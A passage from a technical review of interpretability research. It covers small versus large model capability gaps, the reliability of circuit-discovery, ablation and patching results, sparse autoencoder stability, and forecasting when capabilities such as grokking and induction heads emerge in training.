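| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model has some knowledge that it cannot express by choosing the letter of an answer. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial test that requires no knowledge, only choosing the option that contains a given token. Only the largest model did better than guessing.

They then looked for the mechanism in the 70-billion-parameter model. They calculated how much each component's output directly raised the correct letter's score, and identified 32 of the 5,120 attention heads and 13 of the 80 MLPs. To test these 45 components, they replaced their activations with those from a question with a different correct letter. The model's answer mostly followed the inserted activations, so these components carry nearly all the information about which letter to give.

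The most important heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call correct-letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. Earlier heads supply the information about which option is correct. The correct-letter heads seem to identify the letter partly by its position in the list, since the same signal still explained a third to a half of the effect when random capital letters replaced A to D. That leaves at least half of the effect there unexplained.

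All these interventions were on the largest model, so they show how that model chooses a letter, but not what the 7-billion-parameter model lacks. The smaller model may have no correct-letter heads, or it may have ones that are too weak to affect the answer.

The scores give a rough idea of how much choosing the letter matters. The two larger models are 42 points apart when scored by letter and 33 points apart when scored by text, so most of the gap remains when the model doesn't have to produce a letter. If the 7-billion-parameter model could choose letters perfectly, its letter score would rise from 26% to about 32%, assuming its text score is a fair measure of its knowledge. That increase is 14% of the 42-point gap. Giving it the large model's knowledge but no way to choose letters would close none of the gap, but giving it both might close all of it. When two mechanisms depend on each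 other, their separate shares of the gap don't add up to their combined share, and a low share for one does not make it unimportant.

Size alone does not determine the gap, either. Llama-3.1-8B, a later model only slightly larger than the one that failed, scores 67% on MMLU. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that Chinchilla needed scale for this task because multiple-choice questions are rare in its training data, not because choosing a letter is inherently difficult. If they are right, an explanation based on size must also account for the training data.

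### Do neurons split as models grow?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the evidence for superposition was mostly a misreading. Many researchers think that networks short of neurons use superposition, storing unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. Cammarata trained versions of an improved image-recognition network over a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small version, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons that respond to specific cars.

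On the neuron-splitting account, a small model has a coarse version of what a large model has. In the theory of quanta, by contrast, growth adds new skills and leaves the old ones unchanged. If neurons split, a small model should confuse one car with another much more readily than it confuses a car with a dog. If the small model instead lacks a separate skill, its errors need not stay within a category.

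Cammarata compares small and large image models in an essay he calls an informal working hypothesis. His evidence on language models is about whether neurons are understandable. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main function.

The essay drew praise and strong criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

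More detailed evidence followed in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion from Goodfire, finds that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that the companion's sparsity figures come from one model, and repeats the measurement on 23 open models. The test keeps only the most active neurons for each token and measures how many a model needs to stay within 2.9% of its normal loss.

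In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% at 270 million parameters to 21.5% at 27 billion. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rises in the other three families of ordinary (dense) models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. An explanation of a single prediction therefore has more parts in a larger model, as Tigges and colleagues found for circuits in 2024. This is consistent with Cammarata's account of what each neuron does, since neurons splitting into more specific ones could also increase the count.

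Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If a large model's advantage is that it knows more facts, there may be no small set of components that explains the advantage. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping storage in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. If she is right, small models may have more interference as information passes between layers because their vectors are shorter, even where their individual mechanisms work correctly.

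### Missing, weak or unused

A small model can fail a task because it has no mechanism for it, has one that is too weak, or has one that the prompt doesn't activate. All three can give the same benchmark score, so telling them apart requires experiments on the small model itself.

| Cause | Experiment on the small model | Result that would support the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism missing | Patch components between prompts with different correct answers, and measure the change in probability | No component moves the answer |
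| Present but weak | Amplify the output of the suspected components | The score rises, but not when other components get the same boost |
| Present but not used | Change the prompt or the way of scoring | The score rises with no change to the model, and the same components become active |

The first experiment needs a continuous measure because a weak mechanism may shift probabilities without changing any answers. Even with such a measure, finding no effect is only weak evidence that the small model lacks a mechanism for the task. Even models of the same size sometimes use different circuits for the same task, so the small model may use one that a search based on the large model's circuit could miss.

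A weak mechanism should be faint on every prompt, while an unused one should be strong on some prompts and inactive on others. Scoring Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter model by answer text revealed knowledge that it could not use when answering by letter. The artificial test ruled out lack of knowledge as the reason for its trouble with letters. These tests do not establish whether the letter mechanism was missing or just weak, which would require patching or amplifying attention heads in that model.

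Researchers can fine-tune the small model to investigate the gap, and they also use fine-tuning to forecast when an ability will emerge. Fine-tuning alone can't separate the three causes, because training might activate an existing mechanism, strengthen it or build a new one. The result is easier to interpret if researchers then check whether the improved model relies on heads that already did the same job before fine-tuning.

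None of these tests measures how much of the capability gap could be closed by transplanting internals from the large model into the small one. Lieberum and colleagues, and Tigges and colleagues in their 2024 study, intervened on one model at a time.

The large model's activations can't be transplanted directly into the small model because the two models' vectors differ in length. A linear map trained on both models' activations could translate between them, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did for models with different architectures. But the translated activations may also give the small model the finished answer. A sensible control would be to use the same map to translate activations from components that play no part in the task. Taking activations from before the large model has worked out the answer would also help, because the small model would still have to do the rest.

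## Testing whether an attribution holds

Most of the attributions described so far rest on one search method, applied once to one pair of models. Several studies from 2026 repeated such searches with a different random start, task, model or set of examples, and often found a different mechanism. Each of these variations tests a different claim, so an attribution that holds under one may still fail under another.

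### One task, many circuits

A search for a circuit usually returns only one, even if the model contains others that can do the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for more than one circuit in GPT-2 small on the name task, in which the model must prefer the name that occurs once in the prompt over the one that occurs twice. They treated the model as a graph in which about 32,500 edges carry the output of one component to another. They searched for a small set of edges that could do the task with all the others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty on every edge already used.

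The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each picked the right name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Twenty more runs, with different random starts and no penalty, together used 6,560 different edges. Only 20 of those appeared in every run.

A difference between the circuits found in two models means little by itself. The circuits of a strong and a weak model might overlap by only 4%, but circuits from two searches of the strong model might overlap just as little. Researchers therefore need to compare the overlap between models with the overlap between repeated searches of one model.

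Chen and colleagues also conclude that several distinct circuits are active whenever the model does the task, but their ablations cast some doubt on this. Removing the first circuit's edges from the full model lowers its accuracy to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges are still in place. Either the 96 edges the circuits share matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

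There is some evidence of a common core. Three edges, which lead from the input through the first MLP to one late attention head and then to the output, score 86.7% on their own. Removing any one of them from the full model barely lowers accuracy, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues point out that even this core can be avoided by splitting the prompts according to the order of the names and searching for a separate circuit for each half.

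The three-edge circuit also shows how weak a sufficiency test can be. No edge leads into the head's queries or keys, so the head can't attend selectively to one name. It can only average over the text, where the repeated name counts twice. Presumably it lowers the score of each name in that average, so the repeated name's score drops more. This shortcut works because the test only checks which of two names is more probable. Fewer circuits pass stricter tests. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to get the names right, and by 34% when they had to match the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary.

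### One circuit, many tasks

A component can also be necessary for a task because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for this in five models with two to four billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, the name task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated every component's influence on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components that made this cut in at least half of the examples. They then compared the damage from removing different circuits:

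specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

They did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons.

| Unit | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

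A second method of estimating influence gave gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points. Circuits of heads and MLPs were thus consistent across examples, and for most tasks removing them did more damage than removing a random set with the same size and mix of components. But removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were mostly specific to their task, but they described little of it because different examples used different neurons.

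Some of the overlap comes from using whole heads and MLPs as the units. Gemma 2 2B has 234 of these, so the top 10% is about 23 components. Under the first method, MLPs make up more than 90% of its circuits. The model has only 26 MLPs, so the circuits for any two tasks must share most of their MLPs.

Connections between components may separate tasks better than the components themselves do. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) extracted circuits from five models, treating each circuit as a set of connections (edges). The arithmetic circuits were similar whether the problem used digits or number words, but writing out the same expression without calculating it used a different circuit. Arithmetic circuits also differed from those for grammar and word meaning. This is evidence that circuits differ between broad abilities, which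 is easier to show than a difference between two exams that test similar skills.

Researchers can check whether an explanation of a capability gap is specific by also running every altered model on an unrelated benchmark. Removing twenty retrieval heads from Llama-3.1-8B passes this check, because it lowered scores on MMLU far more than on the knowledge tests.

### The same task in another model

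Researchers often want to apply an explanation of one model to another they haven't studied. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tried this with the name task, starting from the groups of heads that earlier work had identified in GPT-2 small. Each group has a characteristic attention pattern, so Xu looked for heads with the same patterns in three models that use about a billion parameters per token, then switched off one group at a time. The table lists the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

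| Model | Normal accuracy | Previous-token heads off | Induction heads off | Name movers off | S-inhibition heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

A different group matters most in each model. The last entry for OLMoE is misleading, because without its S-inhibition heads the right name's lead over the wrong one fell from 3.95 to 0.95 in log-odds. The heads affected the model's confidence but rarely its answer, so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed this effect.

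Xu added three more tasks (comparing years, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, and recalling which city a person lives in) and reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share a leading group with a comparable effect. This slightly overstates the variety, because previous-token heads lead on the city task in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32 and 38 points. Three models are also too few to separate the influence of architecture, training data and chance.

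The Pythia result is hard to reconcile with the finding of Tigges and colleagues that name movers stay important in Pythia models of several sizes. But Xu selected heads by where they attend, and a head can attend to the right word without contributing to the answer. Either way, finding heads with a familiar attention pattern in a new model is not evidence that they have the same function there.

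### Different examples of one task

Even within one model, a single circuit may be a blend of several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing two tasks on purpose. They measured how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour:

faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

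Faithfulness here is based on the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on addition problems had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on questions about the contents of boxes. A circuit found on box questions scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. But when Rai and colleagues searched on an equal mixture of the two tasks, they found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Almost all of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who had seen only the mixture results might have concluded that one mechanism does both tasks.

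They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, wording or subject, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant stayed faithful on another. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. One-way transfer could mean that one circuit contains the other, so the seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Faithfulness still fell sharply in some of the one-way pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

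The average share of the gap recovered can hide this kind of variation. A transplant averages 0.5 whether it closes the whole gap on half of the questions and none of it on the rest, or closes half of the gap on every question. Calculating the share separately for each kind of question distinguishes the two cases. Rai and colleagues also tried to find the kinds automatically by grouping examples that rely on similar edges. This separated the variants fairly well in the seven clearest cases, but elsewhere it wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

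### Why ablation misleads in both directions

Ablation can hide a real cause because other components compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's direct effect in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, meaning the amount the layer's output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on another prompt and measured how far the score dropped. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers may also depend on the original output. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller.

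In some examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more than usual. Some later MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's score also lowered it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two similar responses on the name task when the name movers are removed. Backup heads attend more to the right name, and heads that normally lower its score attend to it less.

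Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for single heads in several model families, on ordinary text. They measured it like this:

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Ablation would then understate the head's contribution by more than half. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

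Part of this compensation, possibly 30%, comes from normalization rather than from a backup component. Before a transformer converts its final vector into scores, it divides the vector by a measure of its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and affect the scores more.

Comparing a head's direct effect with the drop from ablating it can show whether other components compensate for its loss, and so can ablating several heads together. When two models differ in capability, the stronger one may have more backups, so the same ablation could do less damage in it even if it relies more on the mechanism.

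Ablation can also make a component look essential to a computation it contributes little to, because removing it disturbs later components. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. For example, on Xu's task of continuing a sequence, switching off five selected heads in OLMo's first layer lowered accuracy by 81 points. Switching off five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 58 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18, so most of the drop did not depend on which heads were selected.

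Removing a component sometimes improves a model's performance. When Xu switched off five attention heads in Pythia that attended to the city in question, accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attended mostly to the first token of the text, and their output apparently interfered with the answer. An ablation that raises the score can therefore reveal a capability the model already had. This matters when comparing two models, because the weaker one may have a skill it seems to lack.

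### How patching can create an effect

Activation patching can produce an effect that the network's ordinary computation never has. The risk is greatest when researchers replace a single direction within an activation and choose that direction by training it to change the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the problem with a network small enough to work through by hand. Its input is a number x, and its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x. The output is:

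y = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

The output always equals x, and only unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is connected but dormant, because it is 0 for every input. Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 3 and patches in a run on 5, along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally:

1. The hidden units are (3, 0, 3) in the current run and (5, 0, 5) in the other.
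2. Along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the two runs differ by 2/√2. Making up this difference adds 1 to unit 1 and 1 to unit 2.
3. The patched units are (4, 1, 3), so the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

The output changes exactly as it would if the direction carried the input. But copying the full values of units 1 and 2 from the other run gives (5, 0, 3), and the output stays at 3. The patch changed the output because variation in the disconnected unit activated the dormant one.

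Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task, in an MLP that earlier work had shown to contribute almost nothing. They trained directions to reverse the model's choice of name and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
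|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that can't influence the output eliminates most of that direction's effect. The residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect under the same test, and further experiments supported its role in the circuit. Patching a trained direction can therefore find a real mechanism, but a large effect alone doesn't establish that it has.

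Researchers disagree about how to describe the MLP result. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the observed cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose a check that doesn't depend on settling the definition. They compare the effect of patching the trained direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so a direction can have an effect of 3 where the whole activation has an effect of 1 only if the rest contributes −2. They compared the two patches at 18,221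 places in six small models, where a place is one part of the sentence at one layer. The trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of them.

Most of this excess came from the training objective, which kept rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, the excess largely disappeared. At 4,300 places, the original directions changed the output even though patching the whole activation did not detectably change it the same way. But half of these changes were under about 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. The check has limits, since the trustworthy direction in the table also has a larger effect than the whole activation.

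The same caution applies to comparisons between models, because a steering vector trained on a stronger model's outputs may improve a weaker model by activating something that neither model normally uses.

### Repeating the search with another seed

Explanations that rely on sparse autoencoders also vary with the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents active were less stable than those with a sparsity penalty, so switching from the penalty to a fixed number, which reduces false new latents in crosscoders, may make the latents less repeatable. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the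 latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

Small dictionaries match much better between runs. Venhoff and colleagues found a 93% match for their autoencoder for sentence types, but it had only 15 latents. They counted two latents as matched if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.7, where 1 means identical. A dictionary this small lacks detail, since it can distinguish planning from calculating but can't represent most individual concepts.

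The unstable latents may also matter less than their number suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text, while unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface features of the text. Groups of unstable latents tended to occupy the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed. A claim about such a region can therefore be sound even when a claim about one latent in it is not. Claims that depend on counting latents, as in the audit of the SimPO model, are the most vulnerable to this instability.

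### Causes that are not unique

A circuit can be causally relevant to a task without being the only mechanism for it. Chen and colleagues say this is true of all the circuits they found.

For a capability gap, this defence is strongest when researchers transplant a mechanism. Suppose a weaker model scores 40 and a stronger one 80, and the stronger model has two separate ways of looking up an answer. If transplanting either one raises the weaker model to 70, each recovers 75% of the gap. The two shares can add up to 150% because either mechanism alone is enough to close most of the gap. Similarly, when Bick and colleagues moved attention heads from Llama into its state-space copy, they didn't need to show that no other heads would have worked.

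Other claims do need something close to uniqueness. If a model can do a task in several ways, a weaker model's lack of one circuit doesn't explain why it fails, and removing that circuit from a stronger model may not remove the capability. A transplant also doesn't show how the stronger model normally does the task, since that model may rarely use the transplanted part.

### A checklist in order of cost

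The first two checks mostly require extra runs of the models, the next two repeat the search for a mechanism, and the last two are new experiments.

1. Try a simple baseline. Find out how much of the gap closes with a different prompt or way of scoring. For a trained direction, also patch the whole activation at the same place.
2. Compare the result with a random control of equal size. Draw the random components from the same layers and in the same mix of types, and repeat the draw, as Xu did ten times, because a single draw can be unrepresentative.
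3. Repeat the search with a second seed. The difference between the two models should be larger than the difference between two runs on the same model.
4. Use a second method. Li and Subramani's two methods gave circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task that overlapped by only 23%, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56%. Components that both methods select are better candidates.
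5. Transplant the mechanism into the weaker model. Report the share of the gap recovered, the share that a random transplant of the same size recovers, and the effect on an unrelated benchmark.
6. Predict the result on an unseen model. Write down beforehand which components should matter and how far the score should fall without them. Someone who had studied the name task only in Pythia 1B would have predicted a collapse without the previous-token heads, but in OLMo and OLMoE removing them raised accuracy.

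## Forecasting when a capability will appear in a training run

An explanation of a past jump in capability can be correct without helping anyone predict the next one. Researchers explaining a past jump know which capability appeared and when, so they can search the saved checkpoints for anything that changed beforehand. To forecast a jump, they have to decide during the run which signal to track and what level counts as a warning, without knowing whether the capability will appear at all.

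Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for early warnings from a model's internals comes from looking back at completed training runs. Restricted loss is a typical example, because calculating it requires the key frequencies of the finished network.

### How to score a forecast

An alarm that went off at step 1 of every run would precede every capability, and by the longest possible time. Showing that a signal comes first is therefore not enough. Howe scores forecasts by the following rules:

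1. The capability arrives when a behavioural score crosses a fixed threshold. For copying, the model's advantage on repeated random text must reach 2 nats at two evaluations in a row.
2. The forecaster sees only the measurements so far and may raise one alarm.
3. The lead time is the step at which the capability arrives minus the step of the alarm. A late alarm scores zero, and no alarm counts as a miss.
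4. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of runs in which the capability never arrives but the forecaster raises an alarm.
5. The researcher sets all thresholds on separate runs, allowing at most 5% false alarms.

The fourth rule needs runs in which the capability never appears, and these are hard to obtain. A run that ends without the capability might have acquired it with more training, in which case the alarm was correct. Howe therefore also trains capability-blocked runs, whose data or architecture makes the capability impossible to learn.

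### Signals that researchers found afterwards

The local learning coefficient measures how freely a network's weights can change without raising the loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced it as a measure of a network's complexity. Consider all the weight settings near a trained network whose loss is at most ε above the network's own. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of this region, roughly as:

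volume ≈ c × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the coefficient, c is a constant, and the full formula also has a logarithmic factor. For a network with a single weight w and loss w², the region stretches from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, it is flatter near its minimum and λ is 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A low coefficient therefore means many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so the network is simpler than its number of weights suggests.

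Researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weight settings around a checkpoint, with a preference for low loss:

estimate of λ = n × β × (average loss of the samples − loss of the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this estimate in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. The model learned which token tends to follow which in the first 900 steps, then learned common short phrases up to step 6,500. Previous-token heads formed over the next 2,000 steps. Induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, when in-context learning also improved. The researchers found no significant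 change in the fifth stage.

The coefficient has a big advantage over restricted loss because it can be used without knowing the mechanism beforehand. But Hoogland and colleagues located the boundaries by smoothing the curve and finding where its slope was close to zero. In the middle of a run, a forecaster who saw the curve flatten could not tell whether development had paused briefly or ended, or what would come next. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

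*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found a precursor with better causal support. The researchers trained small transformers on invented biographies that gave each person six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the models on new wordings, so reciting the training text would not help. The models first learned how common each attribute value was. Their performance then plateaued at the level of a model that knows nothing about individuals, for a time nearly proportional to the number of people. During this plateau, the models paid increasing attention to the person's name when predicting an attribute.

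The researchers tested whether attention mattered by training a new model from scratch with attention patterns from a saved checkpoint of the first. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau. This is good evidence that the recall circuit determines when factual knowledge appears. The circuit has not been tested as a way to forecast that point, and calibrating a forecast might be difficult for two reasons. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than untrained ones, so the circuit's quality falls before it rises. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others.

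Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) took an older approach in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, using only the training loss. They trained small transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. The pattern of oscillation across these settings resembled the pattern of which networks generalised within 10,000 steps. The oscillations indicate whether a network will grok, but not when. Large learning rates also increased the oscillations without leading to grokking, so they can cause false alarms.

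### Grokking alarms with a measured lead

Some newer studies do report lead times. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, groups held-out examples by their correct answer and computes a ratio from the network's last internal representation of each:

ratio = average squared distance between group centres / average squared distance of examples from their own centre

The ratio rises when examples with the same answer cluster together. The alarm sounds when it reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on modular multiplication, the alarm sounded 500 to 1,300 steps (950 on average) before test accuracy passed 95%.

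All eight runs grokked, so we can't tell from them how often the alarm would go off in a run that never groks. The lead ranged from 400 steps on addition to 14,800 on a table of permutations, with one run on each of those tasks. Because the lead varies so much, the alarm is a reason to keep training but can't be used to estimate for how long. Golwala describes a fall in the size of the weights as a consequence of grokking because it came after grokking in every multiplication run, but on the permutations it came 12,600 steps before.

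*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses a signal that requires no test data. It measures how much the result of updating a network on two batches of training data depends on their order. The more the loss landscape curves, the more the order matters. Xu tested this on two tasks, translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Perturbations that strengthened this order dependence made networks grok about 32% sooner on commands and 50% sooner on brackets, while suppressing the related part of the updates delayed or prevented grokking.

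The signal rose before grokking in all 15 bracket runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 command runs that did. Xu reports the command result as 11 of 11, excluding the run with no detectable rise beforehand, but a forecaster would have to count that run as a miss. Only two of the 29 runs failed to grok, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Xu also fits a formula for the lead on commands:

lead = 0.149 × (step of grokking)^1.18

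A forecaster can't use this formula directly, because it requires the step at which the model groks, which is what the forecaster is trying to predict. It also fails for slow runs. For the slowest, which took about 115,000 steps to grok, it gives an impossible lead of about 140,000 steps.

### Predicting from the training settings

It is possible to forecast induction heads before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size (the number of texts per update) and the context size (the number of tokens per text), and recorded when induction heads started to form. The following equation fits their results:

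updates needed = 574,000 / (batch size^0.37 × context size^0.62)

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens in each update, the capability is predicted to appear after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 32 texts, the prediction is about 2,170 updates, or 71 million tokens, so larger batches should take fewer updates but more text. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference.

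For induction heads to form, copying must also help the model predict its training data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how often it was followed by the same token as before. When a tenth of the tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the following token matched at least 30% of the time, but not if it matched 10% or 20% of the time. On natural text, induction heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

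A correlation across such a wide range of settings can hide sizeable errors. The Pythia models trained on 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per update, for which the equation puts the transition at about 0.8 billion tokens. When Howe probed five sets of Pythia checkpoints, induction was still absent at 1.07 billion tokens and fully present at the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion. The equation fits OLMo less well. Aoyama and colleagues expected OLMo's earliest public checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, to come after the transition, but Howe found that OLMo was still copying only weakly at 8 billion. The two studies define the transition differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

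Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain why settings should affect the timing. Suppose a model has to find one relevant token in a long text and learn what to do with it. At first its attention is spread evenly, so the relevant token has little influence and the weights that process it learn slowly. Attention cannot improve until those weights have learned something. After that, each speeds up the other, which produces a long plateau and then a sudden improvement. In a simplified model, the length of the plateau is approximately proportional to:

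text length × √(dimension of the token vectors) / number of times the relevant token appears

In an ordinary two-layer transformer, the best fit was instead:

text length^0.80 × dimension^1.29 / number of appearances^0.80

Quadrupling the dimension makes the plateau twice as long under the first formula and six times as long under the second. The theory identifies the right variables, but a forecaster would have to measure the exponents again for each architecture and optimiser.

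### One forecast for each run

An equation based only on training settings gives the same forecast for every run with the same settings. Howe tried to predict the differences between such runs by training 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings and different random seeds. The models learned to copy repeated text between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run.

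The alarm tracked previous-token heads, which supply the first half of the induction circuit, and went off when the strongest one in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the capability arrived, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the capability, about 15% of the time the capability took to arrive.

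A rule based on training loss had the same rank correlation, but its median lead was 50 steps, and in the worst case it triggered 25 steps late. It ranked the runs well because it detected the jump as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by rank correlation alone, and on that measure the internal signal did no better. Howe reports this as a failed prediction and now requires every forecast to be scored on both ranking and lead time.

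Howe measured how much the lead varied in 15 of the runs and used this to forecast that the capability would arrive 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The forecast was correct for all 15 remaining runs. Its range was 300 steps wide, whereas someone who had seen earlier runs but didn't have the alarm could have predicted only a range of 1,750 steps.

Howe then fixed the rule, published it and trained new models with different settings. The third blind test used a revised rule, described below.

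| Test | What changed | Arrivals within the forecast range | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Only the random seed | 15 of 15 | Not part of this test |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | A new artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third blind test | A new learning rate | 5 of 5 | 0 |

These are real forecasts, unlike most of the earlier evidence, but the sample is small. A rule that was right 55% of the time would get five out of five right about one time in twenty.

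### When the precursor forms for another reason

Howe trained 15 capability-blocked runs alongside the original 30. Ten used the same language without any repetition, so copying had no benefit, and five used one-layer models, which cannot form the induction circuit. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15.

This test was easier than Howe had intended. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form even without repetition and cause false alarms, but their scores never rose above 0.061 because the heads had no other use in these models. The test therefore didn't show what would happen if the precursor formed but the capability could not.

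To create that situation, Howe designed a language in which the next token depends partly on the previous one, so previous-token heads help with ordinary prediction. The alarm sounded in all ten blocked runs on this language, as Howe had predicted.

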